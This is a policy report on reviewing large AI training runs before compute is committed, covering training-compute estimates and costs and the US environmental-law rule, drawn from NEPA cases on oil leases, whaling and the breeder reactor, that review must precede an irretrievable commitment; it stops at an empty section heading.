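# Review of large AI training runs before compute is committed

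## What a large training run is and what it means to review one beforehand

A training run is a computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes one. It may be one continuous job or a planned series of jobs. The largest runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The output is a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.

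Some lawmakers and researchers want developers to notify a government, assess the risks or get a regulator's approval before such a run starts. In this report, "review before training" means any of these steps. The United States took a small step toward this in 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training. The case for going further draws on US environmental law, which requires a federal agency to study a project's effects before irretrievably committing resources to it.

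### From chips to release

A frontier model roughly matches or exceeds the capabilities of the best existing models. Building one starts with chips and electricity. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million chips at the end of 2025, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip. They drew 1.9 gigawatts of power. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, an Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion. Nobody builds at that scale for a single model. The same chips go on to run experiments, train later models and serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly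 between research and serving users.

Next, the developer trains many small models to find out which designs and data work, and to fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. These experiments are a significant expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on research computing with what they spent on the final runs behind their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and unreleased models, and much of it was spent before the final run began. The error bars are wide and the sample is small, but the three companies differ enough in size and country that the pattern is probably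 not a coincidence.

The next step is pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The model starts as a set of random numbers, called weights. It processes trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), predicting each one from those before it, and the training process adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by an international group of experts, this takes weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not yet work well as an assistant.

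In post-training, the developer trains the pretrained model further on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models once used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, until researchers found, around September 2024, how to use much more post-training compute effectively. The software company Cursor has since reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training its coding model took more compute than pretraining the base model. A rule that counted only pretraining compute would miss more than half of the compute used to train that model.

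A developer's staff usually start working with a model before the public sees it. This internal use can begin while the model is still being trained. Anthropic described one case in its 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so the company held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before opening an early version to widespread internal use on February 24. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems.

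The last step is release. A developer can offer the model through a website or programming interface and keep control of the weights, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. It can also limit access to selected users. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive security work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

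In practice, developers go back and forth between post-training and testing, and they often update a released model with more training instead of pretraining a new one. To account for this, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to a model after the large pretraining run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

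### How much computation a run takes

The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. (Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, which is a rate, and the two are easy to mix up.) For most language models a short formula gives the total to a fair approximation:

C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, multiplying the parameter by another number and adding the result to a running total. Calculating how to change the parameter to improve the prediction takes about four more. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing scaling methods, uses the same count.

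Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP

For comparison, Qwen3-8B, a small model with published weights, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, converts those figures to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The example run needs nearly 60 times as much compute, almost entirely because its model is bigger.

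How long a training run of 10^26 operations takes depends on the hardware. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an H100. Chips can't sustain their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. If the developer gets 40% of the peak, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

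That comes to about 69 million chip-hours. At the rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the run costs between $104 million and $208 million, not counting experiments, salaries or data.

The 40% is the least certain of these inputs. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports measurements of 39–42%, but for runs on 160 chips at most, and keeping 100,000 chips busy is harder. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% in pretraining for the two Chinese companies, whose chips have slower memory and connections. At 15%, the example run would take 77 days and cost over two and a half times as much.

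Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, so N in the formula should include only these active parameters, as the 500 billion in the example does. The formula also undercounts the operations in reinforcement learning, where the model has to write out answers before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds a pass for writing the answers and another for checking them against a reference copy of the model, which brings the count to roughly 10 operations per parameter per token instead of 6.

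A developer can still make a decent estimate in advance, because it has to choose N, D and the number of chips before the run can start. The European Commission tells developers to estimate their compute before the large pretraining run begins, and accepts an error of 30% either way. For the example run, that allows an estimate anywhere from 7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 began at 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size is large but no longer a record. Epoch AI puts the largest run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the biggest models of 2026. A run that size would take more than a year on the example's chips. Developers are unlikely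 to wait so long, because Epoch AI calculates that runs beyond about nine months do not make economic sense when chips and methods improve so fast that it is better to start later. Instead, developers buy or rent more chips or faster ones. The example cluster is modest by current standards, at under 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### Before training or before release

Review before release means testing or approving a finished model before people outside the developer can use it. The reviewer can ask the model questions, attack it and measure what it does. In a review before training, the model doesn't exist yet, so the reviewer has only a plan, some results from smaller models and whatever the developer can forecast from them.

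Anthropic conducted its 24-hour review itself, after much of the training and before internal use, so it fits neither description. Reviews could also take place at several other points in a project, and a duty to review before training does not rule out any of them.

The duty can take three forms. Under a notification duty, the developer must tell a government about the run before starting it. Under a risk assessment duty, the developer must first work out and record what could go wrong and how it will respond. Under an approval duty, it may not start until a government agrees.

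Proposals often combine review before training with review before release, and it is not always obvious which one a proposal calls for. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) imagines three licences for the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI: one for Microsoft's data centres, one for OpenAI to train a model in them, and one to offer the model to customers. The second is clearly an approval before training. The paper also describes a scheme that would require a licence only for release, with conditions on how safely the developer had trained the model. This is still review before release, because the developer can start training without approval and finds out afterwards whether it trained the model acceptably.

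Calling for review before training has tended to be more ambitious than calling for review before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-discussed proposal, recommended reporting requirements to give regulators visibility into development, and considered licences for release and potentially for development as well. But its minimum standards place risk assessments before release. It lists assessment before training among the stricter practices that frontier models might come to warrant, and describes those practices as nascent.

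### The argument in four premises

Why ask for the earlier review at all, when the later one has so much more to look at? The argument rests on four premises, and the sections that follow test each one:

1. Money already spent on a run distorts later judgement about the model.
2. A model can do harm before its release.
3. A reviewer can know something useful before training starts.
4. Waiting for the review costs less than the review saves.

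Either of the first two premises would be a reason to hold the review earlier. In the example, by the time anyone can test the finished model, the developer has spent $100 million or more that no later decision can recover. The worry is that this sunk cost will influence the developer, and perhaps the regulator, when they judge whether the model is safe to release, though it should not. The second premise does not depend on that influence. Smith gives the case of a foreign state that steals the model from a badly secured computing cluster as soon as it is worth stealing, which even a perfect review just before release would not prevent.

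If both of these premises are false, a government loses little by waiting for the finished model. If either is true, the argument still depends on the third and fourth premises.

Anderljung and colleagues justify regulation partly by arguing that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. That is a good reason for oversight, but it is also a reason to doubt that an assessment written before the run would find the danger. The developer knows in advance how much compute a run will use, to within about 30%, but compute is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do.

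The example run lasts 29 days, so a 30-day review would roughly double the time from having the chips ready to having a base model. How much that delay matters depends on what else the chips could do in the meantime, what competitors do, and how often a review would change the plan.

How much a supporter has to prove depends on the form of the duty. Notification depends very little on the last two premises, because the developer already has the numbers and sending them to a government need not delay the run. A risk assessment is worthwhile only if the developer can foresee something about the model beyond its size. Approval requires the most proof, because a regulator with power to refuse must be able to tell a dangerous run from a harmless one before either has produced a model, and quickly enough to justify the delay. Someone could consistently accept the argument for notification and reject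 it for approval.

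## The environmental-law rule that review must precede an irretrievable commitment

Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 1969 because federal agencies often went ahead with projects without first considering the environmental damage. Senator Henry Jackson, who chaired the committee in charge of the bill, wanted to catch harmful plans "before they got off the planning board", as Snowden recounts in *Judicial Review and Environmental Analysis Under NEPA*.

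An agency must work out whether its proposal is a major action that would significantly affect the environment. If the agency isn't sure, it writes a fairly short study called an environmental assessment. If that ends in a finding of no significant impact, the agency can go ahead. Otherwise it must write an environmental impact statement, a much longer study of the likely effects and the alternatives, and take public comments before it decides.

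Once the review is done, NEPA leaves the agency free to choose the most harmful option it considered. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court explained that the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Under NEPA, a judge can make an agency redo a bad study but cannot make it drop the project. Supporters of review before training are borrowing NEPA's idea about timing, but the law binds federal agencies and not private developers, so it gives AI companies no existing legal duty to conduct such reviews.

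### Where the rule comes from

The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to describe irretrievable commitments of resources, but it does not contain the rule that review must come before them. The last item on its original list of topics for an impact statement was "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that the proposed action would involve. In 2023, as part of a law on the federal debt limit, Congress changed the item to cover commitments of "Federal resources" in a "proposed agency action". This narrows what an agency must describe, though it makes little difference to an oil lease on public land, where the resources are federal anyway.

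The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations telling agencies to begin environmental review "at the earliest possible time". An impact statement had to come early enough to contribute to the decision, and agencies could not use it to justify a decision they had already made. Federal appeals courts read this to mean that an agency must finish its study before it makes any irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources.

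Taken literally, this deadline would be impossible to meet, because every project uses unrecoverable staff time and money from its first day. Even writing an environmental assessment requires some spending. The courts therefore developed a narrower definition of commitment, mostly in disputes over oil.

### Oil leases and the power to refuse

In 1980 the US Forest Service received applications for oil and gas leases in the Palisades, a roadless area of 247,000 acres in Idaho and Wyoming. It approved two kinds of lease. On the more sensitive land, the leases barred companies from using the surface unless the government later gave specific approval. On the other 28,000 acres, a company still had to apply for a permit to drill, but the government could not refuse the permit and could only attach reasonable conditions.

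The Forest Service did an environmental assessment and found that issuing the leases would have no significant impact. It reasoned that a lease does not itself disturb the land and that most leases never lead to drilling. If a company later proposed to drill, the government would study its plan at that point.

In *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument that environmental review of drilling on the 28,000 acres could wait until after leasing. Once the government had issued those leases, it would have to allow drilling even if a later study showed that the damage would be ruinous. The commitment therefore came at leasing, before any ground was disturbed. A government lawyer had told the judges that there was "a very fine line between preclusion and strict control". The judges thought the distinction was clear enough, and that the government had kept only the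 power to control drilling, not to preclude it.

The government also objected that it could not predict the effects of drilling until it knew where the wells would go. This is a good objection, and anyone who proposes to review an AI model before it exists will meet a version of it. The D.C. Circuit let the agency choose between studying the full consequences before leasing and postponing the study, if it kept the power to forbid all activity in the meantime and to reject any plan whose effects it found unacceptable. The agency could not cite uncertainty to postpone the study and also give up that power. The judges drew partly on a 1973 case about the breeder reactor, a technology then still in development.

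Five years later the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, faced the same question on a much larger scale in *Conner v. Burford* (1988). The government had sold more than 700 leases on about 1.3 million acres of national forest in Montana without an impact statement. Again, some leases let the government refuse surface activity, and others only let it impose conditions. The trial judge, fearing a "piecemeal invasion of the forests", had required an impact statement before the sale of either kind. The appeals court thought that went too far and required a statement only for the leases that gave up the power to refuse.

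The Justice Department's brief in *Kohlman v. Lujan*, a related case about another Montana forest, quotes the resulting rule. An agency needs an impact statement before it sells a lease, unless the lease "absolutely prohibits surface disturbance in the absence of specific governmental approval". We can call this the retained-power test, since the study is not too late if the agency can still refuse approval after reading it.

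An agency can pass the test by careful drafting. The Justice Department pointed out that the Agriculture Department had just proposed that every future lease on national forest land include a clause allowing the government to forbid all operations. Under the court's reading, none of those leases would need an impact statement before being sold. This is partly a loophole, since a government that has sold hundreds of leases may find its veto awkward to use. But the clause does shift risk to the buyer, who knows that it may never get to drill and has to decide how much to pay and invest with that in mind.

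### A promise to the Makah

The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) was harder in one respect than the lease cases, where the government's remaining powers were written down. The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State, have hunted whales for some 1,500 years and kept the right to do so in an 1855 treaty. They stopped in the 1920s, when commercial whaling had nearly wiped out the gray whale. After the species recovered, they asked the federal government to help them get a quota from the International Whaling Commission.

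In March 1996, before doing any environmental assessment, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement with the tribe, promising to make a formal proposal to the Commission and to help manage the hunt. It began an assessment in 1997, after a lawyer for animal-protection groups complained, and published a draft within a month. That October it signed a second agreement. Four days later it issued a final assessment that found no significant impact, and the next day it went to the Commission's annual meeting. The Commission approved the quota.

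Two of the three judges held that the assessment had come too late. They placed the commitment in March 1996, when NOAA signed the contract and began to act on it. NOAA could have made its promise to the tribe conditional on the result of an assessment but had not, so if the assessment had then found a serious problem, NOAA might have had to break that promise. The judges compared the contract to the oil leases, calling it a "surrender of the Government's right to prevent activity in the relevant area".

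Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented. He accepted that review must precede an irretrievable commitment, but he thought, in what he considered a close case, that NOAA had not made such a commitment. When NOAA signed the first agreement, the Commission had not approved a quota and seemed unlikely to. Even with a quota, nobody could hunt until the government issued regulations, and the second agreement did not oblige it to issue any. The tribe could not have forced the government to keep its promise, and Kleinfeld found it hard to imagine a court awarding damages. He thought an assessment at that stage would have been premature, like booking the hall and paying the band before the couple are engaged.

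Kleinfeld seems to be right about the retained-power test, since the Makah could not insist on whaling, whereas some of the leases in the oil cases let the company insist on drilling. The majority had a stronger argument that the promise biased the assessment. NOAA wrote in its own document that any sign of the government withdrawing its support would probably lead to a difficult controversy with the tribe. The official who wrote that would have known which answer the agency wanted. Even the trial judge, who ruled for the government, acknowledged that the assessment might have a "subtle pro-whaling bias".

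Kleinfeld replied that agencies always know which answer they want. They don't assess projects they don't want to carry out, and earlier cases allowed an agency to pick a preferred option before finishing its study. If judges punish any sign of a preference in the record, officials will keep their preference out of the record and assign the assessment to people who share it. He would have looked for errors in the assessment, and the majority had not identified any. He also thought that these documents are most useful after an agency has decided, because they give its opponents in Congress and elsewhere the facts they need to stop the project.

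The remedy shows how hard it is to repair bad timing. The Ninth Circuit set aside the finding of no significant impact, suspended the agreement and ordered a new assessment. The majority worried that the new assessment would again follow a decision already made, and considered making NOAA go straight to a full impact statement. Instead, it required a process free of the earlier taint and left the agencies to work out how, but they would have to prove they had done so if the case came back. Agency staff were puzzled, since the judges had not faulted the findings. A spokeswoman told ICT, a Native American news outlet, that "it's hard to go back and change the timing on something" that has already happened.

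The D.C. Circuit, another appeals court, had been more lenient in 1977. It let a federal building project continue even though the impact statement had reached Congress late, because nobody still disputed its contents. Kleinfeld would have done the same for the Makah.

### Why spending is not the same as commitment

None of these cases was decided on money alone, but they suggest that paying or receiving money does not by itself amount to an irretrievable commitment. In Montana the government sold both kinds of lease, and only one kind counted as a commitment. The Ninth Circuit contrasted NOAA's contract with a provisional schedule of timber sales from an earlier case, which was not a commitment because the Forest Service could still change it. The majority also stressed that an agency may start to consider an action, and even support a proposal, before assessing anything. This early work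 costs money, and so does the assessment. The whaling assessment, with its appendix and the finding, came to 200 single-spaced pages full of expensive expert work, and Kleinfeld thought it wasteful to begin such a document before the agency had settled on a policy.

Under the retained-power test, an agency makes a commitment when it gives up the power to stop, which it can do with a signature that costs almost nothing. Spending a fortune is not a commitment if the agency remains free to stop. The test is therefore less helpful to supporters of review before training than they might expect, because their argument often begins with the cost of the training run.

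In 1985, however, the Ninth Circuit required the Forest Service to study the effects of planned timber sales before building a logging road for them. The Service could still have legally canceled the sales after building the road, but the court reasoned that a finished road would make them more attractive than if the Service had considered both together. (Kleinfeld attributed this ruling to a separate regulation about connected projects, which he thought did not apply to the whaling case.) Spending can therefore matter when it buys something that makes a later approval more likely.

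### Growing commitment as a harm

Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, addressed that problem in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Watt* (1983) as a judge on the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for New England. The case concerned an auction of oil rights near Georges Bank, a fishing ground off the New England coast. The Interior Department's impact statement assumed about 1.73 billion barrels of oil. The department then cut its estimate by 97%, to 55.7 million barrels, and decided to go ahead without updating the statement. A trial judge stopped the auction the day before it was due.

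The government argued that holding the auction while the court considered the case would harm nobody, because the buyers would need further permission even to explore and a judge could still cancel the sale later. This argument sounds strong under the retained-power test.

Breyer thought it missed the point of NEPA. After an auction, oil companies would put time and effort into planning, and federal and state agencies would start making their own plans around the leases. Each step would be a link in "a chain of bureaucratic commitment" that gets harder to undo as it grows. A judge could order a new impact statement a year later, but by then it would be much less likely to change anybody's mind. Breyer considered that a harm in itself that a court could act to prevent.

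*Watt* is consistent with the oil-lease cases because the judges were answering different questions. *Peterson* and *Conner* were about when an agency must do its study. In *Watt*, the agency already owed a study before the auction and had probably failed to do it properly, so Breyer had to decide whether waiting would make the failure worse.

He returned to the subject in the First Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989). Maine wanted to build a cargo terminal on uninhabited Sears Island and a causeway connecting it to the mainland. The Sierra Club argued that the impact statement was inadequate and asked for an injunction, an order to stop work while the court decided. The trial judge refused, reasoning that if the Sierra Club won, Maine could remove the causeway and restore the site.

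Breyer objected that people would grow attached to the causeway, though he did not dispute the engineering. Businesses and residents might move to the island and lobby to keep the causeway, and officials find it harder to scrap a nearly finished project than one they have just begun. He wrote that the added risk of environmental damage when officials decide without the facts is itself a real harm to the environment.

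Breyer had to address a 1987 Supreme Court decision, *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell*, about a law protecting land that Alaska Natives use for hunting and fishing. The Court had refused to presume irreparable harm whenever an agency skips the study that this law requires. Breyer answered that the Alaskan law also limits what an agency may do, so if the agency builds in the wrong place, a judge can later make it change course. Under NEPA, a judge can only ask the agency to read another document, so the only chance to influence the decision may be early on.

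This reasoning applies to AI better than anything else in the cases, but it supports some proposals more than others. If the law only requires a developer to assess its risks, a late assessment may achieve nothing, because nobody can make the developer act on it. Late review still has some force if a regulator can refuse to allow a finished model's release, so Breyer's argument for early review is weaker where that power is strong.

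After *Marsh*, a judge deciding whether to grant an injunction must still weigh the likely harm to each side, the strength of the case and the public interest. In *Watt* the balance favoured stopping the auction partly because there was a glut of oil and the government thought it could update its statement within 120 days. In *Marsh*, the First Circuit created no presumption in favour of an injunction and did not order Maine to stop work. Breyer sent the case back for the trial judge to weigh again, and took no view on the outcome. He also offered little evidence for his account of how officials behave. He cited other judges and a legal treatise, and otherwise relied on what he called a fact of administrative life. He may well have been right, but his account is a claim about psychology, and a court's acceptance doesn't settle whether it is true.

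### The rule in 2026

The rule has lost some of its support since then. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court considered an 88-mile railway planned to carry oil out of a Utah basin. A lower court had thrown out the railway's federal approval because the agency had not looked hard enough at the extra drilling and refining the line might cause. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects and that judges must defer substantially to agencies on a study's scope and detail. Rep. Harriet Hageman's office praised the ruling in *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* for correcting decades of misapplication.

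In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court also said that a flaw in a study does not necessarily justify cancelling a project, unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently without the flaw. The case was not about timing, and it did not overrule the oil-lease cases. But if judges apply the same reasoning to late studies, *Metcalf* would probably be decided the other way today, since the majority there never found anything wrong with the assessment's contents. Oddly, the more firmly an agency had committed itself, the harder it would then be to show that a timely study would have changed its decision.

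In February 2025, following an order from President Trump, the Council on Environmental Quality also announced that it was withdrawing its regulations, and the withdrawal took effect that April. Agencies now rely on the Act itself and on their own procedures. The Ninth Circuit had presented its deadline as an interpretation of the Council's regulations, so that deadline has lost its stated basis. The D.C. Circuit relied more on the purpose of the Act, which is to inform a decision while the agency still has options, and that argument remains available. Neither set of precedents has been overruled yet.

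Congress may weaken the rule further. In December 2025, the House passed the SPEED Act, a bill to amend NEPA (Congressional Research Service, *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*, 2026). The Senate passed a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, 2026 (Johansson, *Senate Permitting Bill*, 2026). The House approved it by 249 to 176 on December 1 and sent it to President Trump to sign (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026).

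The act would change both the reviews and the ways to challenge them. Critics worry that shorter timelines and narrower access to the courts will mean less scrutiny (Jones, 2026, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*). Access to the courts matters more for the rule on commitment, because judges created the retained-power test and an agency that ignores it faces few consequences unless somebody can sue.

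## When a technology still under development is ready for review

The oil leases, logging roads and whale hunt were ordinary projects, so officials could roughly predict what would follow if they approved them. Research is harder to review because at the start nobody knows whether the technology will work or what people will do with it. The leading case is a 1973 D.C. Circuit decision about a nuclear reactor, which the court drew on ten years later in the Palisades oil dispute.

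### The breeder programme

Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which is rare. A breeder reactor surrounds its core with the much more common uranium-238, and stray neutrons turn some of that into plutonium, which is also a fuel. Judge J. Skelly Wright (1973), in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, explained that a typical breeder would take about ten years to make enough plutonium to refuel itself and supply a second reactor of similar size. But plutonium is highly toxic, and people can make bombs from it.

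The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of developing nuclear power, built small experimental breeder reactors in the 1950s. By 1968 it had a ten-volume plan to perfect the technology and create an industry ready to sell it. In 1971 President Nixon promised a successful demonstration by 1980. The programme's budget rose from $90.3 million in fiscal 1971 to $130 million in 1972, and the Commission expected to spend more than $2 billion in the years ahead. The Commission forecast 49 commercial breeders in the 1980s, 453 in the 1990s and 733 in the decade after, according to a law review note, *NEPA Evaluation of Technological Research and Development Programs* (1974).

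The Commission accepted that it owed an environmental impact statement for each major facility, and it had already written two. It resisted writing one for the whole programme, and its reasons were not very consistent. It offered to cover the wider questions in its statements on individual plants, but its own chairman had told Congress that adding those questions to a report on one plant would be a big mistake. It was also preparing an "environmental survey" of the whole programme, but would not say whether the survey would follow NEPA's procedures. Its main argument was that a statement on the programme would be premature, because the Commission would have to "look into the crystal ball" to describe the effects of an unfinished technology.

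The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a group that explained scientific issues to the public, sued the Commission. The trial judge ruled for the Commission in 1972 because the programme was still at the research stage. But the judge was plainly uneasy about where to draw the line, remarking that nobody needed an impact statement at the stage of E = mc² but that one was surely needed long before the country had a thousand breeder reactors.

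### Too early or too late

The D.C. Circuit reversed. Wright first gave two reasons why NEPA covered research. He counted the Commission's annual requests to Congress for money as proposals for legislation. He also considered the programme a major federal action in its own right, because developing a reactor that utilities could then build was much like giving them a licence to build it.

He also warned that once a large investment has produced a technology that works commercially, the investment itself creates pressure to use it. A country that spends most of its energy research money on one technology may have no alternative 20 years later. An agency whose legal mission is to develop nuclear power may be tempted to play down the harm.

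Wright called the timing the most difficult question in the case. If an agency writes its statement in the early stages of research, it can offer only guesswork and generalities, and he did not want impact statements modelled on Jules Verne. If it waits until the technology has proved itself, the statement will be thorough and accurate, but the money will be gone and so will the alternatives. He wanted the agency to write late enough to have something to say and early enough for it to matter, and he proposed four questions for finding that point:

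1. How likely is the technology to succeed commercially, and how soon?
2. How much can the agency already know about its effects, and about the alternatives and theirs?
3. How far is the programme making irretrievable commitments and closing off options?
4. How severe will the effects be if the technology succeeds?

He did not say how much weight each of the four questions should carry. The agency was to weigh them first, and a court would then check that it had a rational basis for its answer. He thought all four favoured preparing a statement for the breeder at that time.

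Wright accepted the Commission's own view that the breeder was likely to succeed. The Commission had a detailed schedule running to 1980 and had told Congress it was confident, and the president had committed the nation to the goal. The Commission would have had a better defence if it had described the breeder as unlikely to succeed, but it would presumably have received less funding.

The Commission's own files contradicted the objection that forecasting the programme's environmental effects would take a crystal ball. Its statement for the first demonstration plant estimated how much radioactive waste a single commercial breeder would produce in a year and how much land would be needed to store it. Other Commission studies forecast the number of breeders up to 2000, so the two could be combined to give a national total. The Commission had also published a cost-benefit analysis with projections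 beyond 2000, but the analysis left out environmental costs. Wright reasoned that if these forecasts were accurate enough to use in persuading Congress to fund the programme, parallel forecasts of its environmental effects would be accurate enough for a review.

This is a very good answer to an agency that wants to take two incompatible positions. It doesn't show that the forecasts were good, and they turned out to be very poor.

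The government was spending over $100 million a year on the programme, and the Commission admitted that this had slowed work on other technologies, including rival kinds of breeder. Wright counted both the spending and the research it held back as commitments, using "irretrievable" more loosely than the later oil-lease judges did. Under their retained-power test, the government had committed itself to very little, since it could have stopped the programme in any year.

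The severity of the effects was the easiest to judge. The Commission itself estimated that the country would have some 600,000 cubic feet of concentrated high-level waste by 2000, and that the waste would stay dangerous for hundreds of years.

The Institute had not asked the court to halt the research, so Wright ordered only a declaration that the Commission had to prepare a statement. The Commission did not have to predict what could not be foreseen, and it could say plainly what it did not know and amend the statement as it learned more. For other long research programmes, Wright suggested that the agency consider regularly, perhaps every year, whether a review is due, and give written reasons whenever it decides that one is not.

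### What happened to the breeder

The Commission published a draft in March 1974 and a proposed final version in January 1975, just as Congress was splitting the agency up. The agency that took over its research found that the document amply supported continuing the work, but that significant problems with safety, waste, health and safeguarding plutonium remained unsolved. It issued the final statement in December 1975, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Final Environmental Impact Statement, Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program* (1982).

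So the agency completed its review and carried on, as NEPA allowed. But the review had opened the Commission's assumptions to outside criticism. The Environmental Law Reporter's *A Look at the Present Status of the Breeder Reactor Program* (1975) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency, the General Accounting Office (Congress's auditor), the Rand Corporation and an environmental group all concluded that the Commission had overstated the benefits. For example, the Commission had assumed that demand for electricity would grow by 6.2% a year until 2020, or nearly sixteenfold. The Environmental Protection Agency's forecast for 2020 was about 30% lower, but it still implied more than a tenfold rise, which also proved too high.

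Cost estimates were also rising. The estimate for the demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, rose from $700 million to $1.77 billion in three years. The projected cost of a test reactor rose from $87 million to $933 million. The Commission had once planned on 400 breeders by 2000, but by 1975 the research agency expected between zero and 80.

In 1977 President Carter's administration proposed cancelling Clinch River because it was worried about the spread of plutonium. Congress kept funding the project, and in 1981 President Reagan ordered its completion. The Department of Energy updated the impact statement in 1982 and found no significant new environmental effects, but admitted that a commercially viable breeder was still "decades away". The department did not include a new cost-benefit analysis, partly because the future price of coal, the amount of nuclear power and the date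 of the first commercial breeder were too uncertain for one to be of much use. In 1973 the court had relied on forecasts of this kind to conclude that the Commission could predict far enough ahead.

Congress stopped funding Clinch River in 1983. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Applicants' Motion to Dismiss Proceeding* (1984) asked the licensing board to close the case while the board was considering how to limit the environmental damage from preparing the site.

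The review probably deserves little credit for this outcome. *U.S. Fast Breeder Reactor Program Needs Direction*, a General Accounting Office report, lists the reasons people gave for the programme's delays: nuclear proliferation, weaker demand, poor economics, doubts about safety, and a belief that the Clinch River design was too small, too expensive and out of date. The review may have helped critics make some of these points earlier, but most would probably have come up anyway.

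The cancellation of Clinch River also counts against Wright's fear that investment compels use. By 1982 engineers had finished about 90% of the plant's design, and about $600 million worth of hardware had arrived or was on order. The country still gave up the plant, but it took six years from the first attempt to cancel it. Momentum seems to have made stopping slow and expensive, but not impossible.

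### No proposal, no statement

Wright soon applied his four questions to a much vaguer case, coal mining across the Northern Great Plains, a region covering parts of Montana, Wyoming and the Dakotas. Environmental groups wanted a single impact statement for the whole region. The federal government controlled most of the coal and had commissioned several regional studies, but it had no regional plan. In 1975 the D.C. Circuit decided that officials were "contemplating" one. Writing for the court, Wright used the four questions to consider whether the agencies should already be starting on a statement, and told them to report back on what they intended to do.

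The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), by seven votes to two. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that NEPA requires an agency to have its statement ready when it makes a recommendation or report on a proposal, and "mentions nothing about a balancing of factors". Agencies should consider the environment before then, but a court may not intervene until there is a proposal. Powell also reasoned that without a regional plan, nobody could predict how much coal the companies would mine, so a statement would have nothing definite to analyse. This crystal-ball argument was much stronger here than in the breeder case, where the Commission had a schedule, a budget and a forecast of the number of reactors.

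Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting on this point, thought the majority had left judges only remedies that come too late, because an agency that has already decided will write its study to justify the decision. He considered the four questions a sensible way to identify the few cases where earlier intervention was worthwhile.

*Kleppe* did not overrule the breeder decision. The Environmental Law Reporter's *NEPA Off the Top* (1976) called it "far from clear" that the justices would have rejected the four questions in the breeder case, since the Commission admitted that it had a programme. In *Andrus v. Sierra Club* (1979), the Supreme Court rejected one of Wright's two grounds by holding that a request for funding is not a proposal for legislation. His other ground, that a large research programme can itself be a major federal action, survived.

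An agency openly running something like the breeder programme would therefore probably still have to prepare a statement. But a judge cannot use the four questions to require one from an agency that has not yet proposed anything, and the agency has considerable control over when it makes a proposal.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

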